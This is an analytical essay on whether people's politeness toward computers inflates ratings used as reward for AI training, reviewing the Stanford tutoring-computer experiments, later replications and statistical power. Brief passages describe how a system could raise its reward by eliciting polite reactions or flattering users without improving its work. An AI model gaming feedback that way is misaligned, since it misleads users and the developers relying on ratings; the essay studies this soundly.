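# Politeness toward machines and the inflation of human feedback

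## How politeness can enter a machine's reward

A diner who found a meal mediocre will often tell the chef it was good, then tell a friend the truth on the way home. Survey researchers have long known that people adjust their answers to suit the listener in this way. Since the 1990s, some social scientists have studied whether people do the same with machines, starting with computers that asked users how well they had performed. The question has become more practical because many AI systems now learn from people's ratings, reactions and thanks, and if some of that praise is only polite, the systems learn partly from politeness.

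### Politeness and the media equation

Politeness, in the sense that matters here, is a willingness to give up some accuracy in order to spare someone's feelings or to look considerate oneself. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, built a mathematical model of it. In their running example Bob recites a poem and asks Ann how it was. Ann has a private verdict, from zero to three hearts, and picks a phrase such as "It was good" or "It wasn't terrible". The model gives each phrase w a score:

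U(w) = ω_inf · U_inf + ω_soc · U_soc + ω_pres · U_pres − C(w)

U_inf is high when Bob could work out the true verdict from the phrase. U_soc is high when the phrase implies a good poem. U_pres is high when the phrase makes Ann look the way she wants to, for instance both honest and kind. C(w) is a penalty for longer phrases, and each ω is a weight. In the experiment, 202 participants in the United States chose phrases for Ann under different verdicts and goals, and the model matched their choices well only when it included all three terms. The weight on Ann's own image was higher than the weight on kindness in every condition, even when her stated goal was to make Bob feel good.

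The participants were speaking for an imaginary character, so the exact weights shouldn't be relied on much. But the result suggests one reason people might stay polite with machines. Someone who is sure that a computer feels nothing may still want to seem decent, to an experimenter or to themselves.

Social desirability bias is broader than politeness. It is the tendency to give answers that seem socially acceptable instead of what one privately thinks. Krumpal (2013), in *Determinants of social desirability bias in sensitive surveys*, describes how respondents usually underreport what others frown on and overreport what others admire. Someone who hides a fraud from an interviewer shows the bias without being polite to anyone. Politeness is the part of the bias that the person asking triggers, so it should shrink when somebody else asks.

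In their 1996 book *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass, two communication researchers at Stanford University, claimed that people respond to media as they do to real people and places. They called this the media equation. In their example, if one of them phoned a reader to ask how the book was, the reader would probably say it was fine, but might be less positive if a stranger called. They held that people likewise answer more positively when a computer asks about itself.

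Drawing on thirty-five studies, Reeves and Nass wrote that the response is automatic, that plain text on an ordinary screen is enough to trigger it, and that technology experts show it as much as children do. They explained it by evolution, arguing that for nearly all of human history anything that acted socially was a person, so the brain treats social behaviour as a sign of a person unless it makes an effort not to. They distinguished this from anthropomorphism, the sincere belief that an object is human. People who know that a computer has no feelings can still be polite to it, and they will usually deny having been polite, so asking people whether they are polite to computers is a poor test.

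The book weakens its claim by allowing that people can avoid the response if they think hard enough, because a failed experiment can then be explained away by supposing that the participants were concentrating. The claim is easier to test in pieces, as the research programme CASA, short for "computers are social actors", does. CASA tests whether rules of human social life carry over to computers. Its researchers take a known finding about how two people behave, replace one of the people with a computer, and run the experiment again. The programme's first test of politeness used a tutoring computer.

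### How feedback becomes reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts to make actions that led to high reward more likely. In a board game, the rules determine the reward. No such rules exist for tasks like "write a helpful answer" or "tidy this room the way I like it", so designers turn to people. Human reward is a person's praise, blame, ratings or reactions, used by a learning system as its reward.

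Politeness can reach the system by two routes. In the direct one, a person watches the learner and presses a button or moves a slider after each action, and that signal is the reward. This is slow, since a large system may need far more judgements than people have the patience to give. The other route replaces this live feedback with a reward model, a program trained to predict the feedback people would give. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes how people judge a sample of the system's behaviour, those judgements are used to estimate the reward, and the system then trains against the estimate. For example, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained with three reward models at once, one of which predicts whether a user will give an answer a Love reaction.

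A reward model is trained on what people said or clicked, not on what they privately thought, so any politeness in that data becomes part of what it learns to predict. It then applies what it learned to answers no person has seen.

### Private judgement and inflation

It helps to write a rating as a sum:

r = q + b

Here r is the rating that the person gives, q is the private judgement on the same scale, and b is the inflation, the part of the rating that lies above the private judgement. If the diner thinks the meal deserves a 6 and tells the chef 8, then b is 2. Only r goes into the training data. The inflation can take three forms:

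- It can be the same for everything. Every rater adds two points to every answer, good or bad.
- It can differ between raters. One user adds three points out of habit and another adds none.
- It can depend on what the machine does. A chatbot that says a warm goodbye gets a warm reaction in return, whatever the quality of the help that came before.

The damage depends on which of the three kinds of inflation is present and on how training uses the ratings. Some methods only compare answers, for instance by asking one person which of two is better, so a bonus that both answers share cancels out. Other methods add up rewards over many steps. Even a constant bonus then counts again at each step, so a system can get more reward by continuing than by finishing. Differences between raters do little harm if each rater compares answers side by side, but they do more if generous users mostly see one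 version of the system and strict users another. Inflation that depends on the machine's conduct is the most worrying kind, because the two answers get different bonuses and comparison doesn't remove the difference. A system can then increase its reward by drawing out politeness without improving its work.

Surveys of hospital patients illustrate this last form between people. *Comparing Inpatient Satisfaction Collected via a Web-Based Questionnaire Self-Completion* compared telephone interviews with an online form. Patients scored the behaviour and communication of staff higher on the telephone, but gave rooms and food almost the same scores either way. *Evaluation of patient satisfaction of an outpatient gastroscopy service* compared on-site interviews with later phone calls. Patients rated the nurses' manner and the explanations they had received more highly on site, but not the waiting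 time. Politeness would produce this pattern of higher scores for people but not for things or schedules, though timing and memory could account for some of the difference.

*Are people polite to computers?* (Nass and colleagues, 1999) notes that when human interviewers ask about themselves, the answers are more positive and less varied. A constant bonus would raise the average without changing the spread, so if the spread narrows, the people with the lowest opinions must be adding the most. Kindness works the same way in the model from Yoon and colleagues, where the kindness term depends on what a phrase implies and not on how good the poem was. A learner with such raters can still find out that good work is better than bad work, but the difference in reward is smaller than the difference in quality.

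Only r is visible, so b has to be estimated indirectly. Metz and colleagues note that bias is hard to estimate when human feedback is the only source of reward, and suggest checking the feedback against examples whose correct value is known. The CASA experiments instead randomly assign people to answer either the machine or something else, such as a paper form. Random assignment makes the average q about equal in the two groups, so any difference in average r estimates the difference in average b. This estimate will be too low if people are also polite on paper, perhaps because they expect an experimenter to read the form. Because it is an average, it also doesn't show whether the bonus is constant or one that a machine could learn to exploit.

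### What only looks like politeness

Good ratings alone don't prove that politeness has inflated the reward, since users may simply be satisfied, in which case q is high and b is zero. Often the data aren't enough to tell. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports that users often give Love reactions to close a conversation on a positive note. Such a reaction could express contentment, a polite goodbye or some of each.

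Encouragement is harder to separate. A teacher may praise a clumsy first attempt to keep a pupil going, and people who train simulated agents do give more praise than blame. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) tested how far such feedback depends on what the learner did before. Participants trained a virtual dog and responded to each move with a slider that ran from praise and treats to scolding and a mild electric shock. In the final round, feedback on the same first step tended to be positive if the dog had behaved badly until then and negative otherwise. The participants' manners did not change between the conditions, and they were apparently grading the step against what they had come to expect.

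In the formula, encouragement can look like b that depends on the machine's conduct, but the rater is using it to teach. It therefore matters what raters think their job is and what instructions they receive. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey of the method's weaknesses, noted that the wording of raters' instructions is an arbitrary choice and that no public research had yet studied its effects.

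Flattery raises the other term, q. If a machine's praise leads the user to think better of the machine, the user will give it the same high rating when talking to a friend or filling in a paper form. This may be just as bad for training, since the reward rises without better work. But a remedy for politeness, such as having someone else collect the ratings, would not correct it.

### How large an effect is, and why small studies exaggerate

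To compare experiments that use different scales, psychologists report an effect size. The usual one is d, the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the two groups' averages, and s is their pooled standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If ratings have a standard deviation of two points, a one-point gap between groups is a d of 0.5. Dick, Comer and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful Associations Redux*, use height as an example. In samples of 30 male and 30 female 19-year-olds, d was 0.86, which means that a random male is taller than a random female about 72% of the time. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, though these are rough guides.

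The same example shows how far off an estimate from a small sample can be. In the full survey from which the 60 people came, d was 1.03. Chance made the smaller sample's estimate too low, but it could as easily have made it too high. This becomes a problem when journals mostly publish statistically significant results, because in a small study only a big difference can reach significance.

Altoè, Bertoldo and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis*, work through a case in which the true d is 0.20 and each group has 33 people. Only an observed d beyond 0.49 in either direction counts as significant. The study has a 13% chance of reaching significance, and significant results overstate the effect about threefold on average. Results from a large replication project they cite fit this pattern, with an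 average effect of 0.403 in the original studies and 0.197 in the replications. Similar inflation appears in a study of brain recordings, *Sample size critically shapes the reliability of EEG case–control findings in psychiatry*, where 98.6% of the significant features in samples of 30 had effects more than five times as large as in the full data.

Altoè and colleagues argue that the way to guard against this is to settle on a plausible effect size from outside the study before trusting its result. For politeness toward machines, the obvious source is research on politeness between people, where the effects seem modest. In *Comparing Inpatient Satisfaction Collected via a Web-Based Questionnaire Self-Completion*, none of the differences in satisfaction with staff exceeded 0.35. In *Assessing courtesy reporting bias in facility-based surveys on person-centred maternity care*, Jiwani, Mutua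 and colleagues (2025) expected new mothers to rate their care more kindly inside the clinic than over the phone, but found no significant difference. Scores were 70.2% in the clinic and 69.3% by phone in Nairobi, and 56.8% and 57.5% in Lusaka. The samples were large enough to detect a gap of about four percentage points.

If the true effect with machines is also 0.35, a study with 48 people per group would detect it 40% of the time and, when it did, overstate it by more than half. The first experiment on politeness to a computer had only ten people per group. With groups that small, an observed difference must reach a d of about 0.94 to be significant in a standard two-sided test, so a true effect of 0.35 could be significant only if the observed effect were at least 2.7 times as large.

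## The Stanford tutoring computer

In CASA's first test of politeness, Clifford Nass and several colleagues had Stanford students take a staged lesson and a test on a computer, then rate the experience. They varied where the students gave the rating. *Computers are social actors*, a 1994 conference paper by Nass, Steuer and Tauber, presented the research programme, and Nass and colleagues published a full account of the politeness study in 1999. Heyselaar (2023) repeated the experiment from the original scripts and describes the procedure in detail in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*.

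### The lesson and the rating

Each student sat at a computer that displayed 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date. After each fact, the student rated on a three-point scale how much they already knew about it. The experimenters said the program would pick facts from a pool of 1,000 to suit the student's knowledge, but everyone got the same 20 facts in the same order. The pretence made students feel that they were interacting with the computer and not just reading from it.

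The students then took a test of 12 multiple-choice questions, supposedly selected at random from 5,000 but again the same for everyone. The questions had no objectively correct answers, although the students believed they did, so the researchers could tell every student that they had got the same 8 right. To leave no doubt about which rating of the computer would be polite, the researchers had the screen display praise for its teaching alongside each result. After a question about teenagers and rock music, for example, the text credited the computer with very useful facts and ended, "Therefore, this computer performed extremely well."

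The students then rated how well 12 adjectives, including "competent", "helpful" and "warm", described the tutoring session, and how well 9, including "accurate" and "fair", described the scoring session. Each rating ran from 1 (describes very poorly) to 9 (describes very well), and the researchers combined all 21 into one index. Ten students answered on the computer that had taught them, ten on an identical computer in the next room and ten on paper. Answering on the same computer is like telling the chef what you thought of the meal, while answering on the second computer or on paper is like telling a friend on the way home.

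The researchers kept the program as impersonal as they could. It had no sound and no pictures of people or characters. Its text used "this computer" and never "I", addressed the student as "you" and not by name, and avoided words that implied a self or emotions. A critic could have attributed any politeness to a cheerful character, so leaving out such cues made a positive result more surprising. But the program still praised itself, and praise is a social act, so the lesson was less neutral than it looked. The self-praise also limits how widely the result applies, because most people who rate a product have not just read on its screen how good it is.

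### Higher and less varied ratings

Heyselaar reports that the students who answered on the same computer gave an average rating of 5.6, against 4.5 for those in the next room. The paper group also gave lower ratings than the same-computer group, a pattern called the same-source effect. If the students in the next room answered frankly, the average inflation was 1.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.8. Even 5.6 was a lukewarm rating on a nine-point scale, where the midpoint is 5. *The Effects of the Media Equation on Children* (Chiasson, 2004) describes the scale as having ten points, which would put 5.6 almost exactly in the middle.

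Nass and colleagues had also predicted that answers given on the same computer would vary less. Reeves and Nass explain the idea using the example of Ed Koch, a mayor of New York who liked to ask people "How am I doing?" Nearly everyone tells the mayor that things are fine, while a newspaper's pollster hears good, bad and middling opinions. On this reasoning, when answers vary little, people are probably hiding their real opinions.

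To test the prediction, the researchers took each adjective in turn and calculated the standard deviation of the ten students' answers in each condition. The average was 2.0 on the same computer and 2.5 on the different one, a narrowing that a constant bonus can't produce. The simplest rule that turns a spread of 2.5 around 4.5 into a spread of 2.0 around 5.6 is a straight line:

r = 2.0 + 0.8q, so b = r − q = 2.0 − 0.2q

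As before, q is the private judgement, r the rating and b the inflation. A student who privately thought the lesson deserved a 2 would report 3.6, while one who thought it deserved a 7 would report 7.6. The least satisfied students would inflate their ratings the most, and the gap between satisfied and dissatisfied students would shrink by a fifth.

The rule assumes that the more varied answers were the honest ones, which the experiment didn't check. Careless answers also vary, and picking numbers from 1 to 9 at random gives a standard deviation of 2.6, close to the 2.5 for the students who answered in another room. Those students didn't necessarily answer at random, but walking to another room could have made them less attentive, and the spread alone can't distinguish inattention from candour. Ratings bunching up near the top of the scale doesn't explain the narrower spread, because an average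 of 5.6 leaves plenty of room above it.

The statistical evidence for the difference in spread is also weaker than it looks. For a single adjective, the standard deviation in one group of ten would have to be about twice that in the other to be significant, and 2.5 is only a quarter more than 2.0. The researchers reached significance by treating the 21 adjectives as separate observations. But the same ten people rated all of them, so one unusually harsh student could widen the spread on most adjectives at once. The researchers also combined the adjectives into one index, which makes sense only if they largely measure the same attitude. The narrower spread therefore hints at politeness but shouldn't count as a second, independent proof of it.

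### The voice study and the overlapping reports

In a second study in the 1999 report, also with 30 people, the computers spoke. Reeves and Nass describe an experiment of this kind. Everyone heard a recorded human voice teach the facts and praise the teaching. One group then heard the same voice on the same computer ask for an evaluation, another heard a different voice on a different computer ask for it, and the rest gave their evaluation on paper. The results followed the same pattern as with text.

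Reeves and Nass also found that the effect was no larger with voices than with text, and concluded that people need very little prompting to respond socially. Groups of ten are too small to support that conclusion. Each study's d has a standard error of about 0.5, so the two effects would have had to differ by about 1.4 to be reliably distinguished.

The number of separate experiments is less clear because the published accounts differ. In their book, Reeves and Nass describe 22 people in two groups, who rated 22 adjectives, with the second computer across the room from the first. Ratings on the same computer were higher for 20 of the 22 adjectives. The book describes the paper questionnaire as a later experiment, which the researchers ran after colleagues asked whether the placement of the computers had caused the result. The 1999 report instead describes a single study of 30 people, with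 paper as one of three conditions. Even the fact about how many teenagers kiss on a first date differs. It is 30% in the book and 43% in the procedure that Heyselaar took from the 1999 report.

In a paper on computers as teammates, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) credit the politeness finding to unpublished data from Nass, Moon and Carney, who wrote the 1999 report, and cite the 1994 conference paper for the CASA programme in general. The data in the 1999 report therefore probably existed at least three years before publication. Heyselaar treats the 1994 and 1999 reports as accounts of one experiment, citing the earlier for the finding and the later for the method. The 1999 report is best read as the full version of work Nass had been describing for years, so the conference paper, the book and the report shouldn't count as three independent confirmations.

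If the researchers added the paper condition later, as described in the book, they could not have randomly assigned students among all three conditions. The paper group might then have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the use of paper.

### Politeness without thinking

When the researchers explained their prediction afterwards, every participant denied having changed an answer to be polite to a computer. Reeves and Nass believed the denials and concluded that the politeness was unconscious, although people who had not been polite would have denied it too. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) developed this into a general explanation based on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of mindlessness. People act mindlessly when they respond to a familiar cue with a familiar routine and overlook what is different about the situation.

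On this explanation, the tutoring computer sets off the student's usual way of dealing with a teacher because it communicates in words, takes turns and does a teacher's job. When the same computer then presents questions about its teaching, the student answers kindly out of habit, before considering that a computer has no feelings to hurt. Nass and Moon call politeness an overlearned behaviour, meaning one that people have practised so often that they do it without deciding to.

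Nass and Moon distinguish this from anthropomorphism and from deliberate social behaviour, and argue that neither can explain the results. Nass had not always made this distinction, and the abstract of a 1992 talk, *Computers Are Social Actors*, described computer-sophisticated people as showing anthropomorphism. The later view fits the choice of participants better, because Reeves and Nass deliberately recruited daily computer users, many of whom could program, as the people least likely to believe that a computer had feelings.

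Reeves and Nass explain the media equation by evolution, which is a different claim from mindlessness. If politeness toward computers is a mindless habit carried over from dealing with people, practice with computers could weaken it. Heyselaar points out that a few decades of experience should make almost no difference if the politeness comes from evolution.

The evolutionary argument also omits a step that the experiment depends on. Students had to treat two identical computers as two individuals, so that an unkind word to one would not offend the other. Nothing in the ancestral environment obviously prepares people to do this. Reeves and Nass saw the difficulty and asked what the second computer was supposed to be independent of. Their results suggest that people treat each physical machine, or each voice, as a separate individual, but evolution doesn't explain why.

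Reeves and Nass acknowledge a finding that seems to point the other way, that people are more truthful about sensitive topics with a computer than with an interviewer. Both findings can be true. People admitting to heavy drinking worry about what another person will think, and with a computer there is no interviewer to judge them, whereas people rating a tutor are commenting on whoever or whatever asked the question. But this means people don't treat computers like people in every respect, even within a single questionnaire.

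### Other explanations

Many people first object that the students were being polite to the programmer. When Reeves and Nass asked participants about this, none said they had thought of the programmer, and those who had used two computers assumed that the same person had programmed both. The second answer is more useful, because students who wanted to spare the programmer's feelings should have been just as kind on the second computer, and the same-source effect should have disappeared. The argument still relies on participants' reports of their own thoughts, which Reeves and Nass accept about the programmer but not about politeness.

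Sundar and Nass tested the objection more directly in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction* (2000). They gave all participants the same interaction but told some that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmer. The two groups responded differently. A second study replaced the programmer with an imagined person in another room and again found differences. In a similar tutoring study that Chiasson describes, people who had to keep the programmer in mind found the computer less friendly and less effective than did those who had to keep the computer in mind.

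Sundar and Nass take the differences as evidence that people respond to the computer itself. The studies do show that thinking about a programmer differs from thinking about a computer. But both groups were told which one to think about, so the comparison can't show what people do without that instruction. It also doesn't measure whether the same-source effect shrinks when people have the programmer in mind, which is what the objection is about.

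The experimenter was part of every condition, so ordinary politeness toward the experimenter would raise all three averages and cancel out of the comparison. It could affect the comparison only if moving to another computer made the ratings seem more anonymous or more official.

Participants sometimes work out what a study is about and give the answers they think the researchers want. Reeves and Nass report that nobody guessed that the study concerned politeness or that the number of computers mattered. The design supports this claim, because each student saw only one condition and had nothing to compare it with. A weaker form of the problem remains, because students who read repeated praise of the tutor might have inferred that the researchers hoped for good ratings. The praise may have been fresher in the minds of students who stayed at the same screen.

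The most serious rival explanation is the change of room or medium. Students who went next door had a short break, a change of scene, and were no longer facing the computer that had just taught them. Any of these could lower a rating. The paper group changed medium instead, and Heyselaar notes that Nass and colleagues acknowledged that this alone might have made a difference. Heyselaar left the paper condition out of the replication for that reason. It helps a little that the two comparisons have different weaknesses, but both interrupted the lesson in a way that the same-computer condition did not.

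The best answer to this problem comes from a related experiment that Chiasson summarises. Everyone completed the lesson and the questionnaire on one computer, in the same room and medium, and only the voice varied. Ratings were higher when the voice that had taught the lesson also asked the questions than when a new voice did. A recorded voice belongs to a real speaker, so politeness toward a human being is again a possible explanation, but the design makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to walking down the corridor.

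None of these experiments included a human tutor, so they could not show that people are as polite to computers as they are to people. The results would look the same if people were somewhat polite to a computer and much more polite to a person. Later studies that made this comparison found differences. In Aharoni and Fridlund (2006), people tried harder to make a good impression on a supposedly human interviewer than on a computer one. Shechtman and Horowitz, in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, used an experiment with text-based conversations to challenge the view that people interact with computers as they do with other people.

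### What ten people per group can detect

The Stanford findings mattered to survey researchers, who were using computers partly to get franker answers. Tourangeau (2001) presented Nass's central thesis as a reason to think a computer interface might bring social desirability bias back into an interview. Tourangeau and two colleagues later criticised the experiments for their tiny groups, reliance on students and laboratory setting.

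The group size is the biggest problem. Heyselaar gives a t-value of 3.5 for the difference between 5.6 and 4.5. With ten people per group, this converts to an effect size of

d = t × √(1/10 + 1/10) = 3.5 × 0.447 ≈ 1.57

With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen student from the same-computer group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen student from the other group about 87% of the time. The effect is nearly twice the 0.8 that psychologists conventionally call large, which would be remarkable for a difference in manners that the students don't notice.

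Across the two kinds of comparison in both 1999 studies, the effects range from d = 1.07 to d = 2.06. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.1 to 2.0 for the smallest effect and about 0.9 to 3.1 for the largest. An effect of 0.1 would be too weak to matter for most purposes, while at 3.1 almost everybody in one group would outscore almost everybody in the other. The four comparisons are not independent, because each study uses the same ten people in the same-computer group for both of its comparisons. If they happened to be generous raters, both effects would be too large.

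The following table gives the chance that a study with ten people per group finds a significant difference between two conditions, using a two-sided test at the usual 5% level. The last column gives the chance that two such studies both find one.

| True effect (d) | One study succeeds | Two studies both succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 12% | 1% |
| 0.50 | 19% | 3% |
| 0.80 | 40% | 16% |
| 1.32 | 80% | 64% |

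If the effect of politeness toward computers were as small as the effects in the patient surveys, two successes in a row would have been very unlikely, and so would a d as high as 1.57. The effect may really have been large for these students and these computers. Or Nass and colleagues may have tried other versions, measures or analyses that didn't work and were never published. There is no direct evidence of this, but researchers in the 1990s rarely registered their plans in advance, so readers can't rule it out.

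The experiments are decent evidence that students rated the computer more kindly when they gave their ratings on that same computer, but very poor evidence of the size of the effect. A designer could not correct for the inflation by subtracting 1.1 points from a machine's ratings. Reeves and Nass suggested a more robust approach for product tests, collecting ratings on paper or on another computer. Where a human interviewer had helped people use the product, they suggested showing people two products and asking about the differences, reasoning that people busy comparing don't think about which answer would be polite.

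Heyselaar calculated that a study would need 64 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect (d = 0.5). A replication run in 2022 used this calculation, tested 132 people, and found no same-source effect.

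## Repeating the experiment on later machines

Starting in 2002, researchers repeated the politeness experiment with pocket computers, a virtual character, websites and smartphones, and in 2022 with desktop computers again. Most of these studies found a weaker same-source effect than the Stanford studies did, or none. For comparison, some moved people to a second machine and others gave them a paper form, and this difference matters when explaining the weaker results.

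### Small computers and schoolchildren

Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff (2002), in *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, tested politeness toward personal digital assistants (PDAs), the pocket computers that preceded smartphones. Each of 25 people did seven tasks on one of four PDAs or an early smartphone. Participants gave fewer "likes" and more "dislikes" when the device was present than when it was absent, the opposite of what would be expected if they were being polite to it.

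People's success on the tasks explained their opinions much better than the presence of the device did. At Stanford every student had received the same score, but in the Swedish study people really succeeded or failed. With only about five users per device, a few frustrating sessions could have hidden a modest politeness effect. Goldstein and colleagues wanted more research before drawing firm conclusions.

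Chiasson stayed closer to the original design, testing 39 Canadian children aged 10 to 12 and 33 university students. The computer taught them 15 facts about animals, asked 12 questions and praised its own teaching. The participants then gave their opinions, either on the same computer or on paper, using a five-point scale with each point labelled, for example "very dumb" or "dumb".

The children rated the computer itself 4.49 on average when they answered on it and 4.03 when they answered on paper. This effect was large (d of about 1.05) and significant at Chiasson's strict 1% threshold. But their averages over all the questions, 4.19 on the computer and 4.02 on paper, did not differ significantly. The students rated the computer 3.86 on screen and 3.68 on paper, and their averages over all the questions were 3.70 and 3.65. Neither difference was significant.

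The Stanford index consisted entirely of questions about the tutoring and scoring sessions, and Chiasson asked about both. The students' average for the tutoring session was 3.71 both on the computer and on paper. For the scoring session, it was 3.61 on the computer and 3.62 on paper. These differences are almost zero, but with 16 or 17 people per group, a true d of up to about 0.7 would still be compatible with the results.

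I would not dismiss the children's result, even though Chiasson's overall conclusion was negative.

Across Chiasson's three experiments, children chose the most positive answer a third of the time, which left little room for politeness to raise their ratings further. They also worked in pairs, sometimes chatted, and were glad to be out of class. All of this would raise ratings on paper as well as on the computer, so it more likely hid a difference than created one. Some participants called a computer "he", and one said "I didn't want to hurt its feelings", whereas everyone at Stanford denied having been polite.

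### A virtual character and a website

In 2009, researchers tried the experiment with MAX, a life-sized virtual man. Sixty-three people talked with MAX for ten minutes and then rated it on four scales: competence, friendliness, naturalness, and activity or dominance. Some answered questions from MAX, some filled in a paper form while facing MAX, and the rest filled in the form in another room.

The only significant difference was that people rated MAX as more competent when MAX asked for the ratings than when they gave them on paper in the same room (d = 0.66). With about 21 people per group, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0 to 1.3. The study also made eight comparisons, between MAX and two paper groups on four scales. If these were independent and politeness had no effect, at least one would still come out significant about a third of the time.

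The pattern is also odd if politeness caused it. People in another room had the least reason to spare MAX's feelings, so the gap should have been widest for them. And friendliness ratings did not differ significantly, though a polite person might be expected to be most generous there.

A 2010 experiment with 72 people varied the computer and the website on its screen separately, to find out whether people treated the machine or the site as the one asking. Changing the computer made no significant difference, but changing the website did (d = 0.49), though the interval from 0.02 to 0.96 only just excludes zero.

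If that result is real, it changes what counts as the "same source". People may see each website as a separate adviser, whichever computer they view it on. Stanford students in the 1990s apparently treated each computer as a separate individual, but they mostly used computers for email and word processing. People who spend their time on websites may have less reason to think of the machine itself as someone.

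### Smartphones, including people's own

In 2018, researchers at the University of Würzburg in Germany replaced the desktop computer with a Samsung phone. The phone taught 108 volunteers 20 facts about Canada and asked them 12 questions. It then told everyone that they had got 8 right and that it had prepared them well. People then rated, on a ten-point scale, how "analytical", "helpful", "useful" and "informative" its teaching was. One group gave their ratings on the phone that had taught them, another on a second Samsung of the same model, and the third on their own phones.

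Ratings on the tutor phone were slightly, but not significantly, higher than on the second Samsung. A later review gives the effect as d = 0.015 with a 95% interval from −0.31 to 0.62. These figures can't both be right, since the middle of that interval is about 0.15. The original report gives a p-value of 0.82 after correcting for the three pairs of groups. That fits a d of about 0.14, whereas a d of 0.015 would give a p-value above 0.99. The review's d almost certainly has a misplaced decimal point, and the effect was about 0.15, or a third of a point on the ten-point scale.

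The own-phone group rated the tutor phone lower, with an average that works out at about 6.6, against 7.9 from the people who answered on the tutor phone. The difference is 1.3 points (d = 0.57, with an interval from 0.10 to 1.04). The researchers suggested that people side with their own phone and mark down other phones. In support of this, the 17 people who felt closest to their own phones gave the tutor phone an average of 5.6. The other 19 gave it 7.4, which was not significantly different from the ratings given on the tutor phone.

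This is suggestive, but nobody randomly assigned people to feel close to their phones. Someone very attached to their own phone may think less of an unfamiliar Samsung regardless of where they answer. To check this, the researchers needed to split the tutor-phone group by closeness too, but they compared both subgroups with that whole group. The 17 people's ratings also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points, so a few very harsh ratings could account for much of the low average.

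Even if the difference is due to who asked, it has two possible explanations. In the notation r = q + b, the experiment shows only that b was about 1.3 points higher on the tutor phone than on people's own phones. If people are frank on their own phones, ratings on both Samsungs were inflated, and moving people to a second unfamiliar device removed little of the politeness. If people rate a rival too harshly when answering on their own phone, b was negative in the own-phone group, and the ratings on the Samsungs may have been honest. A paper group would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the researchers had dropped it.

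The result also does not show how people rate an app that runs on their own phone, because the app and the familiar device no longer compete.

The Würzburg team also reported that answers varied more on people's own phones, and took this as a sign of honesty. But the team measured how much each person's four answers differed from one another, while the Stanford researchers had measured how much people differed on each adjective. Someone who honestly thinks a phone is equally helpful, useful and informative will give similar answers without being polite.

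### The direct replication

Each of these studies changed the machine, the lesson or the questionnaire, so a weak result could be due to that change. Heyselaar instead followed the original scripts as closely as possible with 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands. Their average age was 22.7 and about three quarters were women. After the lesson, 74 answered the questionnaire on the same computer and 58 on an identical one in the next room.

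Both groups gave an average rating of 5.7. The effect size was −0.03, a tiny difference in the opposite direction from the one expected from politeness. The spread of answers didn't differ significantly either. Politeness should have made it smaller on the same computer, but the average standard deviation was 2.2 there and 2.1 on the other computer.

The 95% interval for d runs from about −0.37 to 0.32. This rules out an effect near the 1.57 from Stanford, and the medium effect of 0.5 that Heyselaar designed the study to detect, but not a small effect. If the true d were 0.35, about the largest difference in the hospital surveys of staff ratings, a study of this size would have only a 50% chance of detecting it.

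The table sets the studies side by side. The effect sizes for the 2004 experiment are calculated from its averages and standard deviations.

| Published | Machine | People | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Desktop computer, text version | 30 | Same computer or another one | 5.6 v 4.5, d = 1.57 |
| 2002 | PDAs and a smartphone | 25 | Device present or absent | Fewer likes and more dislikes when present |
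| 2004 | Desktop and handheld computers, children | 39 | Same computer or paper | Opinion of computer: 4.49 v 4.03, d = 1.05; all questions: 4.19 v 4.02, d = 0.39 |
| 2004 | Desktop and handheld computers, adults | 33 | Same computer or paper | Opinion of computer: 3.86 v 3.68, d = 0.43; all questions: 3.70 v 3.65, d = 0.15 |
| 2009 | Virtual agent MAX | 63 | MAX or paper | Higher on one of four scales, d = 0.66 |
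| 2010 | Websites | 72 | Computer and website both varied | Computer: not significant; website: d = 0.49 |
| 2018 | Smartphones | 108 | Same phone, another phone or own phone | Against another phone: d = 0.15; against own phone: d = 0.57 |
| 2023 | Desktop computer | 132 | Same computer or another one | 5.7 v 5.7, d = −0.03 |

Two of the later studies, the smartphone study and Heyselaar's, compare a machine with an identical second machine and provide an effect size. Weighting them by their precision gives a combined d of 0.03, with an interval from about −0.24 to 0.31. This rough estimate leaves out the website experiment, but it is a better guide than the original result to how much people inflate ratings for one of two identical machines.

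### Was the original result a fluke?

The simplest explanation is that there was never much of an effect and the Stanford researchers were lucky. But if the true d had been 0.35, groups of ten would have produced a difference as large as the one at Stanford only about 1% of the time.

If the Stanford study and Heyselaar's were unselected studies of the same effect, sampling error would produce results this different only about three times in a thousand. So either the effect shrank over the years, or something in how the original result came about made it too large. Unpublished attempts or analyses would make such a difference less surprising.

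An older objection to the Stanford study is that walking to another room might lower ratings by itself. In Heyselaar's study, the Dutch students also walked next door, and their ratings were no lower. The change of room is therefore unlikely to explain a gap of 1.1 points, unless the walk affected students more in the 1990s.

The average rating given on the same computer was almost the same in the Stanford study (5.6) and the Dutch one (5.7), but the average given in the next room rose from 4.5 to 5.7. If the Dutch students had thought as little of the lesson as the Stanford students apparently did, and had only stopped being polite, both of their averages should have been about 4.5.

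The Dutch students may just have liked the lesson more. They came from another country and another generation, and they were learning about American culture from facts that were decades old, so comparing such different groups can't settle much. But the numbers don't look like a simple loss of politeness, and it's still possible that people were polite in both rooms.

### A machine that is no longer new

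Heyselaar prefers the explanation that people treat machines socially only while the technology is new. A computer that taught, marked answers and commented on its own performance would have been new to the Stanford students but ordinary by 2022.

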